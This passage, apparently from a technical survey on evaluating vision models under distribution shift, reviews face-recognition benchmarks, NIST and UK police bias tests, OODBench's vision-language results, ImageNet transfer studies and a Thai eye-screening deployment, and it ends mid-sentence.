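AdaFace, a 2022 training method, reached 99.8% on LFW, 99.2% on CFP-FP, 97.9% on AgeDB, about 96% on CALFW and 94.6% on CPLFW. On IJB-C, it accepted 97.4% of same-person pairs at an FMR of one in 10,000. On TinyFace, its top candidate was right 72.0% of the time, and KP-RPE, a 2024 method that uses the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, raised this to about 76%. TinyFace can therefore still be used to tell models apart. LFW is no longer useful for this because an accuracy of 99.8% leaves only 12 wrong pairs, a few of which are mislabeled.

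In RFW results published in 2019, a network trained with the ArcFace method was right on 92.2% of white pairs, 88.0% of Indian pairs, 84.9% of African pairs and 84.0% of East Asian pairs. The Chinese service Face++ scored 92.5% on East Asian pairs and 87.5% on African pairs, so the order of the groups depends on the system. All these scores are far below those on LFW because RFW deliberately uses difficult pairs. Just as RFW scores are reported separately for each group, testers should report BRIAR scores separately for each distance and camera angle.

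Most of these sets have a weakness as tests of shift, because the tester fits the threshold to the shifted data, much as oracle selection does for hyperparameters. On LFW and the sets modelled on it, the tester divides the pairs into ten parts, chooses the best threshold on nine and measures accuracy on the tenth. On IJB-C, the tester sets the threshold from the test set's own different-person pairs. Both procedures measure whether the embeddings can still separate people, but a threshold chosen elsewhere might fail badly on the same images. To check this, a tester should fix the threshold on ordinary images, apply it unchanged to the shifted ones and report both error rates.

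### Holding out an ethnic group or a camera type

In *Learning Meta Face Recognition in Unseen Domains*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2020) adapted domain generalization to faces. In one test, they treated four ethnic groups as domains, training a model on three and testing it on the fourth. In the other, they trained on all four groups and tested on datasets where something other than ethnic group changes: age, pose, glasses, near-infrared light, or an identity-card photograph compared with one taken on the spot. In both tests, the people are absent from the training data and the model doesn't change after training.

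Their method imitates this test during training. At each step:

1. Choose one training domain to play the part of the unseen one.
2. Calculate the loss L_S on the other domains and take a trial step from the current weights θ: θ′ = θ − α∇L_S(θ).
3. Calculate the loss L_T(θ′) on the domain that was set aside.
4. Update the original weights to reduce γL_S(θ) + (1 − γ)L_T(θ′).

Here α is the size of the trial step and γ balances the two losses. The second loss favours updates that also help on a domain that wasn't used to compute them. If the network starts from weights trained on web photographs of celebrities, as face networks usually do, its earlier training data already included people from every group, so the group set aside is new only to the last stage of training.

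### Wrong names, shared identities and withdrawn photographs

Labels in large training sets often come from web searches, and a search for one person's name also returns pictures of others. Label errors in a test set can make a low false match rate (FMR) impossible to measure. If one in 10,000 "different-person" pairs shows the same person under two names, a perfect system would appear to have an FMR of one in 10,000. Testers should check the highest-scoring false matches by eye before counting them.

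Training and test sets may also share people, because both often consist of celebrities. A model that has learned to recognize a particular actor will do better on new photographs of him than on photographs of someone it wasn't trained on. Removing duplicate images leaves different photographs of the same person, and matching names can miss people whose names are spelled differently in the two sets. A tester can look for shared people by comparing each test person's embedding with each training person's average embedding and checking the closest matches by hand.

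A model tested on RFW may have already seen its photographs in training, because they come from MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of about ten million photographs of 100,000 people that many researchers have used to train models. Microsoft withdrew the collection in 2019 after criticism that the people in it had not consented. The University of Washington withdrew MegaFace, which was built from Flickr photographs, in 2020. Copies and cleaned versions still circulate, so new models may have trained on withdrawn photographs. Researchers who refuse to use these photographs can't repeat older experiments exactly.

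### NIST's tests on undisclosed images

NIST avoids part of this problem by keeping its test images secret. Developers submit compiled software, and NIST runs it without examining how it works. Grother, who presents the programme for NIST, describes it as free, independent and open to developers worldwide. NIST renamed the programme in 2023, from Face Recognition Vendor Test to Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

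The images include visa photographs, police mugshots, border crossings and pictures from kiosks, and NIST reports results for several combinations of these separately. Rankings change with the type of image. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that ROC_020 had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photographs in the March 2026 results. For one-to-many search, Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between developers have narrowed.

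The pandemic caused a sudden distribution shift when people began wearing masks. In July 2020, NIST drew masks onto photographs and ran 89 existing algorithms on them. The best had an FNMR of about 0.3% without masks and about 5% with them, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of the masked faces. By the end of the year, the best new algorithms had error rates between 2.4% and 5%. For most algorithms, the FMR was 10 to 100 times as high when both photographs had masks as when only one did, because two people in similar masks look alike. A test that measured only the FNMR would have missed this. These rates are estimates, because drawn masks lack the folds, shadows and reflections of real ones.

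For demographic differences, NIST's method depends on the error:

- **False matches.** NIST compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003 and calculates the rate for combinations of five regions, five age groups and two sexes.
- **False non-matches.** NIST compares medium-quality photographs from airport immigration with good portraits, at a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00001.

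False non-matches and false matches also have different causes. NIST attributes many false non-matches to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or short people. False matches occur even with perfect photographs, for example when a group was rare in the training data. Better lighting can therefore remove a difference between groups in false non-matches without changing the difference in false matches.

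In 2019, NIST reported that most algorithms showed demographic differences. False match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) found that disparities remained in the September 2026 results.

The size of such a disparity depends on the summary measure. If four groups have false match rates of 1, 1, 1 and 100 per 100,000, the worst rate is 100 times the best, about 32 times the geometric mean and about 4 times the ordinary mean. NIST lists all three ratios. Like worst-group accuracy, the ratio of worst to best is sensitive to chance when there are many groups.

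The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects that error rates can be small even when the ratio between groups is large. In one NIST example, the FMR for Black women was ten times the rate for white men, but still only 0.1%. That may be tolerable at a door that checks one person against one photograph. In a search of 1,000 photographs, however, the formula above gives an FPIR of 63% for Black women and about 10% for white men.

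### The UK police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec algorithm used for these searches. The laboratory photographed 401 consenting actors, extras and police cadets. It added a custody-style picture of each to about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches with the person's photograph in the database and 3,914 with it left out.

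Without a threshold, the right person was the top candidate in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so there was almost no difference between groups. The differences appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold:

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, white | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
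| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR is 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women, a ratio of almost 100. At 0.70, the rate for white women rises to 14.9% and the ratio falls to about 5, but the difference grows from about 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio of 100 is very uncertain because the rate for white people at 0.80 is consistent with a single false positive. Only 60 Black women took part, and the standard error of their 9.9% is 2.6 points. The difference between Black and white people is still far too large to be due to chance.

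Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false positives in this test but created a disparity in TPIR instead, with rates of 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. The rate for Black men was 83.0%. No threshold in the table gives both a high TPIR and equal rates for all groups.

People in the database are most directly at risk from a false positive, because they may become suspects. The National Physical Laboratory also measured which groups the false candidates came from. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates. When the laboratory reweighted the probes to match arrest records, Black women's share fell to 9%, and the share of searches with any false candidate fell from 34% to 13%. A subpopulation shift like this can greatly change the overall false positive rate even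 when the algorithm and threshold stay the same.

The test was easier than police work in two ways. The photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas CCTV often shows a small, blurred face from above. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test. If every comparison had the same independent risk of a false match, an FPIR of 2.7% in the test would become about 94%. The true figure is probably lower, since the risk is concentrated in some groups, but the rates in the table don't apply to the full database.

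The software was also old, dating from 2020, and Cognitec has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

### How the police responded

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) points out that a trained operator and an investigator check every candidate, and that police treat results as intelligence, not evidence. It describes the bias as limited to certain circumstances and adds that, at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches for someone in the database. If that figure comes from the test above, police must be using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

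Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known of the problem for over a year, since September 2024. The chiefs raised the threshold, which cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. They reversed the decision within about a month, after forces complained of fewer leads.

That fall doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. If m is the share of searches for people who are in the database,

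share of searches with a candidate = m × TPIR + (1 − m) × FPIR

Suppose m, the share of searches for people who are in the gallery, is 15%. If the TPIR fell from 100% to 92% and the FPIR from 48% to zero, the share of searches returning a match would fall from 56% to 14%, and nearly all the lost matches would have been wrong. If m were instead 56%, with no false positives, and blurred probes reduced the TPIR from 100% to 25%, the share would also fall from 56% to 14%, but every lost match would have been right. Rerunning old searches for people whose identity police later confirmed would help to distinguish the two cases.

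Human review is a weaker safeguard than the Home Office suggests. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarizes an inspection that found investigators didn't always corroborate a match before acting on it. The inspectors couldn't be certain whether the bias had contributed to wrongful arrests. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes a case in which Thames Valley Police told a man that his arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology, although officers had themselves compared the pictures.

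The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says the data protection regulator learned of the results only shortly before they became public. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a separate test reports that a replacement from Idemia has settings with no significant variation between groups. The test may have missed small differences, so the police should still measure error rates by group once the system is in use.

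### Live cameras in the laboratory and on the street

Live face recognition systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports two tests of the same algorithm. The algorithm identified 89% of the people on the watchlist in the National Physical Laboratory's test, but 50.7% in a University of Cambridge trial with paid actors, at the threshold Essex Police used. Outdoor light, movement and crowds may explain the difference, but the two tests also used different people and set-ups.

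The laboratory test confirms that the FPIR rises with database size, from one in 57,000 with 1,800 people on the watchlist to one in 5,700 with 18,000. Essex Police had earlier promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure that came from tests of another company's algorithm. Scores from different algorithms aren't on the same scale, so that threshold gave no assurance about the force's own system.

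The tests also produced different results on demographic differences. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that the laboratory found no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that in the Cambridge trial, the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. The laboratory's rates were also higher for Black men (94%) than for white men (86%), so the results may differ mainly in statistical certainty.

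Police usually report the number of false alerts. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, counts 2,067 of the London Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 as true. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a trial on London's railways produced one false match among more than 500,000 faces and no arrests directly from the technology. These counts show that false alerts are rare at the thresholds in use, but they can't show how many wanted people walked past undetected, because nobody knows who they were. To estimate that, a tester has to put volunteers on the watchlist and send them through the crowd, as the Cambridge researchers did with their actors.

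## Testing vision-language models that answer in text

The vision-language models in this section take an image and a question and answer in text, whereas a face recognition system returns a similarity score. An image encoder, often one trained like CLIP, turns the image into features. A connecting layer maps these features to the inputs of a language model, which writes the answer.

A vision-language model that answers in text has no fixed list of classes. When asked what a photograph shows, it may answer "a terrier", "a dog" or "a pet on a sofa", and the tester has to decide which of these count as correct. Two wordings of the same question can also produce different scores on the same images. Developers often keep the training data secret, as OpenAI did with CLIP's.

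### How OODBench selects its questions

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, avoid open-ended answers by asking whether a picture contains a particular object. They look for objects that models have probably learned poorly, either because the object has little to do with the main subject or because it has an unusual form, such as a skateboard made of cake. The procedure is largely automatic:

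1. Take labelled images from COCO (everyday photographs), LVIS (everyday scenes with finer categories) and the driving datasets nuScenes and Cityscapes.
2. Use CLIP and BLIP-2, another model trained on images and text, to score how well each image matches each category name.
3. For each of the two models, flag an object in an image if its score is below 0.05 or if another category scores higher on the same image.
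4. Call the pair of image and category "simple" if one model flags it and "hard" if both do.
5. Have people inspect a sample of the flagged pairs.
6. Ask two questions about each pair, such as "Does this image contain a book?" and "Does this image not contain a book?"

This produced about 77,000 questions. Capping each dataset and difficulty level at 6,000 questions left about 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard ones. The paper's abstract reports 40,000 image-category pairs, but each pair has two questions, so there are only about 20,000 pairs. The ordinary set consists of randomly chosen pairs that the filter didn't flag.

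The filter relies on a property of contrastive training, the kind that CLIP uses. With ideal training, the score of image x and text c would be

f(x,c) = τ log[p(x,c) / (p(x)p(c))] + b(x)

Here p(x,c) is the probability that the image and text occur together, p(x) and p(c) are their separate probabilities, τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. A low score for "bottle" therefore suggests that captions of such images rarely mention a bottle. Captions usually describe the main subject of a photograph, so a model trained on them may learn less about the other objects.

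### Scores on ordinary and flagged pairs

The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how models released in 2026 perform. The last two columns split the hard score by question wording. Both can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall because each pair has one question of each kind.

| Model | Ordinary | Simple | Hard | Hard, "contain" | Hard, "not contain" |
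|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 41% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% | 44% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 30% | 91% |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% | 52% | 66% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 70% | 62% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% | 57% | 76% |
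| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 68.9% | 68.7% | 50% | 88% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% | 66% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 71% | 59% |

(For Qwen2.5-VL on simple pairs, the paper's main table has 64.7%, but the scores on the four datasets average 68.9%. The same table also appears to swap precision and recall for DeepSeek-VL2 and Qwen2.5-VL.)

Accuracy was 22 to 33 points lower on hard pairs than on ordinary ones. It also varied by dataset, with GPT-4o scoring 81.3% on the hard pairs from Cityscapes, 70.5% on COCO, 58.9% on nuScenes and 41.7% on LVIS. Because LVIS supplies 27% of the simple questions but 13% of the hard ones, the overall averages understate the difference between the two levels. Weighting the four datasets equally widens GPT-4o's gap between simple and hard questions from 8.2 to 11.7 points.

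Larger models weren't consistently better. The version of Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters beat the version with 7 billion on hard pairs from three of the four datasets.

### How wording and marking change the score

DeepSeek-VL2 appears to find 30% of the hard objects with one wording and 91% with the other, on the same images. Lin and colleagues mark each answer by looking for the word "yes" or "no", which probably explains part of the gap. In one of their examples, GPT-4o is asked whether a picture does not contain a book, and it answers that no, the image does not contain a book. The picture does contain a book, so the expected answer is "no", and the reply is marked correct even though GPT-4o missed the book.

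A model that misses an object can therefore score 50% on the pair by beginning both answers with "no". A model that misses the object but handles the negation correctly answers "no" and then "yes", and scores zero. This is how all ten models could score below 50% on the hard LVIS pairs, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy on OODBench therefore depends on how a model handles negation as well as on whether it finds the object.

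In some cases, asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the scores as much as the shift did. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 63.5% to 73.5% for Gemini and from 59.1% to 69.3% for InternVL2. But on ordinary pairs, GPT-4o fell from 92.0% to 78.1% and Llama-3.2 from 92.7% to 74.5%. Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning from unfamiliar data reinforces false assumptions, but that can't explain a large fall on ordinary pairs. Marking errors are another possible cause, because longer answers give a keyword rule more chances to go wrong.

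### From recognizing to counting to comparing

A second test uses images with at least two labelled categories. The model first has to determine whether an object is present, then count the objects of one category, and finally determine whether one category has more objects than another. It earns a point for the comparison only if its count is also correct.

| Model | Present: ordinary | Present: hard | Count: ordinary | Count: hard | Compare: ordinary | Compare: hard |
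|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 81.4% | 44.2% | 38.3% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 87.6% | 56.7% | 51.1% | 40.2% | 33.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini | 91.4% | 72.3% | 58.4% | 42.8% | 35.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 76.4% | 48.3% | 36.0% | 30.8% | 24.4% |

Across the ten models, scores on hard pairs ranged from 37.7% to 76.4% for presence, 20.3% to 42.8% for counting and 12.1% to 28.4% for comparing.

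In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o lost 18 points on presence, 12 on counting and 6 on comparing. These scores don't support their conclusion that the shift hurts logical reasoning most. When GPT-4o's count was right, its comparison was also right in 64% of ordinary cases and 68% of hard ones, so the lower comparison score on hard pairs comes from counting errors.

The labels are also less certain for counting. In one street scene, the dataset labels one fence, while GPT-4o counted two and Gemini listed several. The correct count depends partly on the convention for where one fence ends and the next begins.

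### Whether the flagged objects are outside the training distribution

A small bottle beside a person is hard to notice, but photographs with small bottles are common. Lin and colleagues use several kinds of statistical evidence to argue that pairing such a photograph with the word "bottle" is nevertheless out of distribution, because training texts rarely connect the two.

They first examined 50 open models whose disclosed training data included COCO. They applied the same filter to COCO's training images and checked whether any text about an image in a model's training data named the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, the upper confidence limit of the overlap was at most 5%. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that at least 89% of comparable models would meet this criterion. With a stricter limit of 2%, only 27 models qualified and the lower bound fell to 39%.

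This is good evidence that the training texts rarely named these objects in these images. However, the models had trained on the images, and they could have learned the word "bottle" from other photographs. The calculation also treats the 50 models as independent, although they come from about a dozen families that often share data. The 50 include only two of the ten models in the main results, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B.

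To carry the result over to the test images, Lin and colleagues compared flagged pairs from COCO's training and validation sets using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = ‖μ_train − μ_val‖²

Here μ_train and μ_val are the average representations of the two sets. Each representation combines DINOv2 image features with the category. The upper confidence limit was 0.00042, slightly below the 0.00045 that can arise between random halves of the training pairs, so the two sets are practically indistinguishable. But this similarity weakens the case for a shift in the images, because the test pictures resemble pictures on which the 50 models trained.

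The training data of GPT-4o and Gemini is private, so the evidence that the flagged images are unfamiliar to these models is their drop in accuracy on them. The drop was larger than any found in 2,000 random reassignments of the labels "ordinary" and "flagged", which rules out chance, and it was similar in size to the drops of two open models. However, accuracy would also drop if the flagged images were familiar but difficult.

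Lin and colleagues anticipate this objection. They used an object detector, YOLOv8, to collect difficult COCO examples and tested nine models on them. Accuracy fell by 6 to 33 points on these examples, compared with 12 to 28 points on OODBench's hard pairs, and the models that lost most on one set tended to lose less on the other. Only 206 of the 5,079 hard COCO pairs (4%, not the 0.04% printed in the paper) were also in the detector's set. The comparison shows that different examples are difficult for a detector and for two image-text models, but not that either set is outside the training distribution.

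The filter is a more likely source of the difficulty. As written, its second rule flags every object in a photograph except the one with the highest score, so it mostly separates main subjects from everything else. The filter also selects objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 match poorly, and several of the tested models have image encoders similar to theirs.

When Lin and colleagues replaced the two filter models with GroupViT and LiT, accuracy on COCO changed by at most 2.2 points. But the replacements also learn by matching images with text, so they may share the original filters' weaknesses. Lin and colleagues based the benchmark's settings partly on the tested models' results. Using two filter models gave lower scores than using one, three or four in most cases, which they took as a sign that two came closest to the models' true OOD data. They chose the threshold of 0.05 partly because it gave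 the largest gap between simple and hard pairs for Llama-3.2. As with LAION-C, a benchmark tuned this way is hard even if its images are familiar to the models.

Results from a newer benchmark suggest that selecting images with one model can make a test especially hard for related models. For *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 30,752 images of 560 concepts, including recent, fictional and culturally specific ones. They then selected 14,285 images that a version of CLIP matched poorly with their concepts. They tested 37 models from 2021 to 2025 that match images with text but don't write answers. Every model recognized fewer of the selected images. The average drop was 39 points for models from 2021, the year of CLIP's release, and between 20 and 25 points for each later year. Older models may be weaker in general, but we would also expect this pattern if the filter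 penalizes the models most closely related to CLIP the most, as ImageNet-A's filter did with ResNet-50.

OODBench is therefore better evidence that models overlook secondary objects than that they fail on unfamiliar data. Such oversights can still matter in use, since a pedestrian at the edge of a street scene is a secondary object. To find out whether size is the cause, a tester can crop and enlarge the object and ask the model again. If the model then recognizes the object, it knows the category but failed to notice the object in the full image.

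### Why models fail on specialized images

Medical and molecular images are a clearer case of unfamiliar data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, tested models on both, as well as on synthetic images and natural shifts, and found that they struggled outside common training domains. They considered three explanations:

- The model misunderstands what the question or the class name means.
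- The image encoder doesn't extract the necessary features.
- The features are adequate, but the model doesn't map them to the right answer.

They identified the faulty mapping as the main obstacle. For instance, a model may have features that distinguish two kinds of tissue without having learned which medical term belongs to which. Adding solved examples to the prompt significantly improved results. This fits the faulty-mapping explanation, because examples can show the language model how to use the encoder's features without changing the encoder's weights. However, examples can also clarify what a class name means, so the improvement alone doesn't exclude the first explanation.

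A tester with access to a particular model's encoder can investigate why the model fails. If a linear classifier trained on the encoder's features succeeds where the full model fails, the features contain enough information for the task. If replacing a technical term with a plain description raises accuracy, the model probably hadn't learned what the term means.

Distribution shift could also undermine the benefit of examples. Zhang and colleagues found problems when the examples and test images came from different domains, had different proportions of each class, or differed in a misleading correlation. For instance, if all the example scans with a tumour come from one machine, the model may treat that machine's image style as a sign of a tumour, much as pathology models can confuse a medical centre with a type of cancer. Labelled examples from the new domain also change the test conditions,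 so testers should report scores with and without them separately.

### Controls for a yes-or-no test

1. Ask about absent objects as well as present ones. OODBench balances "yes" and "no" by negating the question, which also tests whether the model understands negation. Asking "Is there a bottle?" about pictures with and without bottles avoids this. Report the share of present objects found and the share of absent objects wrongly reported, because a model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right.
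2. Write several wordings before seeing any scores, and use all of them on every image. Report the range as well as the average. If changing the wording reverses the order of two models, the test can't rank them.
3. Match the ordinary set to the shifted one. For each small bottle in an unusual scene, include a bottle of similar size in an ordinary scene, with a similar number of other objects around it. Keep each dataset's share the same in both sets.
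4. Require a fixed format for the final answer, and check a sample of the marking by hand. Count refusals and unclear answers separately.
5. Have people answer the same questions without seeing the labels. Remove questions on which they can't agree, and check the label when they agree on a different answer.
6. Calculate the margin of error from the number of images, not questions.
7. Record the exact model version and the date. On nearly the same 10,000 hard COCO questions, GPT-4o scored 66.5% in one of Lin and colleagues' experiments and 73.7% in another, a difference they attribute mainly to the version.

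## Estimating reliability before deployment

A model's benchmark score measures its accuracy on the benchmark's own images, which may not predict its accuracy at a new site. Accuracy on shifted images often rises in line with accuracy on unshifted images, but on Camelyon17, accuracy on unshifted images barely predicted how a network would do at a new hospital. A good score is therefore a reason to try a model at a site, but its accuracy still needs to be measured there.

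### Whether ImageNet gains carry over to practical tasks

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned each of 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 56.5% and 83.4%, on six practical tasks. They tuned the learning rate and other settings extensively for every network so that a poor choice of settings wouldn't hide a better design.

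Across all 19 networks, higher ImageNet accuracy seemed to go with better results on the tasks, but the trend almost disappeared among networks above 70%. For those networks, the last column gives the gain expected from ten more points on ImageNet, based on the slope of the fitted line. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Task | Measure | Gain per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Where proteins are in a cell | Macro F1 | 2.9 |
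| Caltech Camera Traps | Animal species | Accuracy | 1.1 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Skin cancer | Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Plant disease | Accuracy | 0.2 |
| APTOS 2019 | Severity of diabetic eye disease | Weighted kappa | 0.1 |
| EuroSAT | Land use from satellites | Accuracy | 0.0 |

Even the two larger gains are uncertain. The correlations for the six lines range from 0.05 to 0.44, and with at most 19 networks, none of them clearly differs from zero.

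A flat line can also mean that a task is nearly solved, as with handwritten digits, where a mediocre network already reaches 99%. Fang and colleagues checked this for APTOS, a dataset from a public competition whose winning entry had a kappa of 0.936. With extra data, larger images and more augmentation, their ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the larger ResNet-152 reached 0.890. Stronger colour and shape augmentation alone could add about 0.03. Performance on APTOS could therefore still improve, but using a network with higher ImageNet accuracy didn't help.

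These experiments don't measure accuracy under distribution shift, because every network was trained on labelled images for its task and the camera-trap test used only locations seen in training. They are relevant to users who plan to fine-tune a model, for whom more local data or better augmentation may help more than the newest network.

### Household objects from around the world

Two datasets let researchers test models on the same kinds of object in different regions. DollarStreet has about 38,000 photographs of 96 kinds of household object from 54 countries in four regions. GeoDE has about 61,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object from six regions. In both, the people who took the photographs also labelled them.

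In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) matched the datasets' classes to ImageNet's and tested 98 models, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2. For each test set, they fitted a line relating the models' accuracy on that set to their accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | Points gained per ImageNet point | Total gain in points |
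|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 18.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 37.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 63.0 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 51.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 73.4 |

On GeoDE, the total gain was 33.5 points, also well below the gains on the ImageNet variants. Drawings in web training data may explain part of the steep rise on sketches and renditions, but not the one on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs. A ten-point gain on ImageNet came with a 15-point gain on ObjectNet's household photographs. A tester who expected the same on DollarStreet would have seen a gain of only about five points.

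Richards and colleagues also measured the gap between the regions with the highest and lowest accuracy:

gap = max |P_i − P_j| over all pairs of regions i and j

Here P_i is the accuracy in region i. Europe had the highest accuracy and Africa the lowest. ResNets had an average gap of 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model was more accurate on average but had slightly larger gaps, at 17.0 and 6.5 points. On DollarStreet, accuracy in Europe rose almost twice as fast as accuracy in Africa.

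On DollarStreet, the accuracy gap between regions grew by only 2.5 points from the average ResNet to the best CLIP model. Richards and colleagues stress that it more than tripled from the weakest model to the best, but this comparison overstates the trend for anyone choosing among usable models, because a model that recognizes very little in any region can't have a large gap. On GeoDE, better ImageNet accuracy didn't predict a larger or smaller gap. DollarStreet households also differ in income, so geography may not be the only cause of the gap there.

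*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, tests possible ways to narrow the gap. Of five training techniques applied to a ResNet-50, only AugMix narrowed it on both datasets, by 0.9 points on DollarStreet and 1.9 on GeoDE. The other four narrowed it on one dataset and widened it on the other. Larger models and more training data didn't reliably narrow it either, although a mid-sized DINOv2 had the smallest gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points.

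Retraining the last layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet images had a much larger effect. Average accuracy on other DollarStreet images rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. On GeoDE, which was not used in the retraining, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.0% and the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. Part of the gain on DollarStreet probably comes from learning what the dataset's labels mean rather than from seeing more regions. Retraining on an equal number of European photographs would show how large that part is.

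All these models date from 2023 or earlier. The results are a reason to measure a newer model's accuracy by region, but a tester can't use them to predict how large the gap between regions will be.

### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors can recognize it in photographs of the back of the eye, and Google developed a deep learning system to do the same. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes a validation of such a system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were clear enough to grade, so the validation couldn't show how often a clinic would produce images that weren't.

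For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited 11 Thai clinics over eight months to study the system in use. They interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. The problems they found came from both the images and the way the clinics worked.

Image quality shifted because lighting varied between clinics, and some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. Google's system was built to reject such images instead of guessing. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Accuracy on the remaining images doesn't account for these rejections. If a system rejects 21% of images and is right on 95% of the rest, only about 75% of all images get a correct automatic result.

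Under the original workflow, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease, and nurses lost time retaking photographs. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This reduced unnecessary journeys without any change to the model.

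The system processed images on remote servers, so slow internet connections also delayed screening. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. A more robust model wouldn't have fixed these delays, and no set of test images would have revealed them.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients whom the Thai programme screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The deep learning system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. It found 91.4% of these cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images. In total, 31.5% of patients received a referral, but this figure combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so we can't tell from it how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph.

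According to *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, nobody had yet validated solutions to the practical problems of slow connections, missing electronic records, operator errors and camera faults. MDedge reports that a primary-care programme in the United States also had trouble capturing usable images.

### Predicting accuracy from confidence

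A new site usually has plenty of images but no labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a way to estimate accuracy from these images, called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It works as follows:

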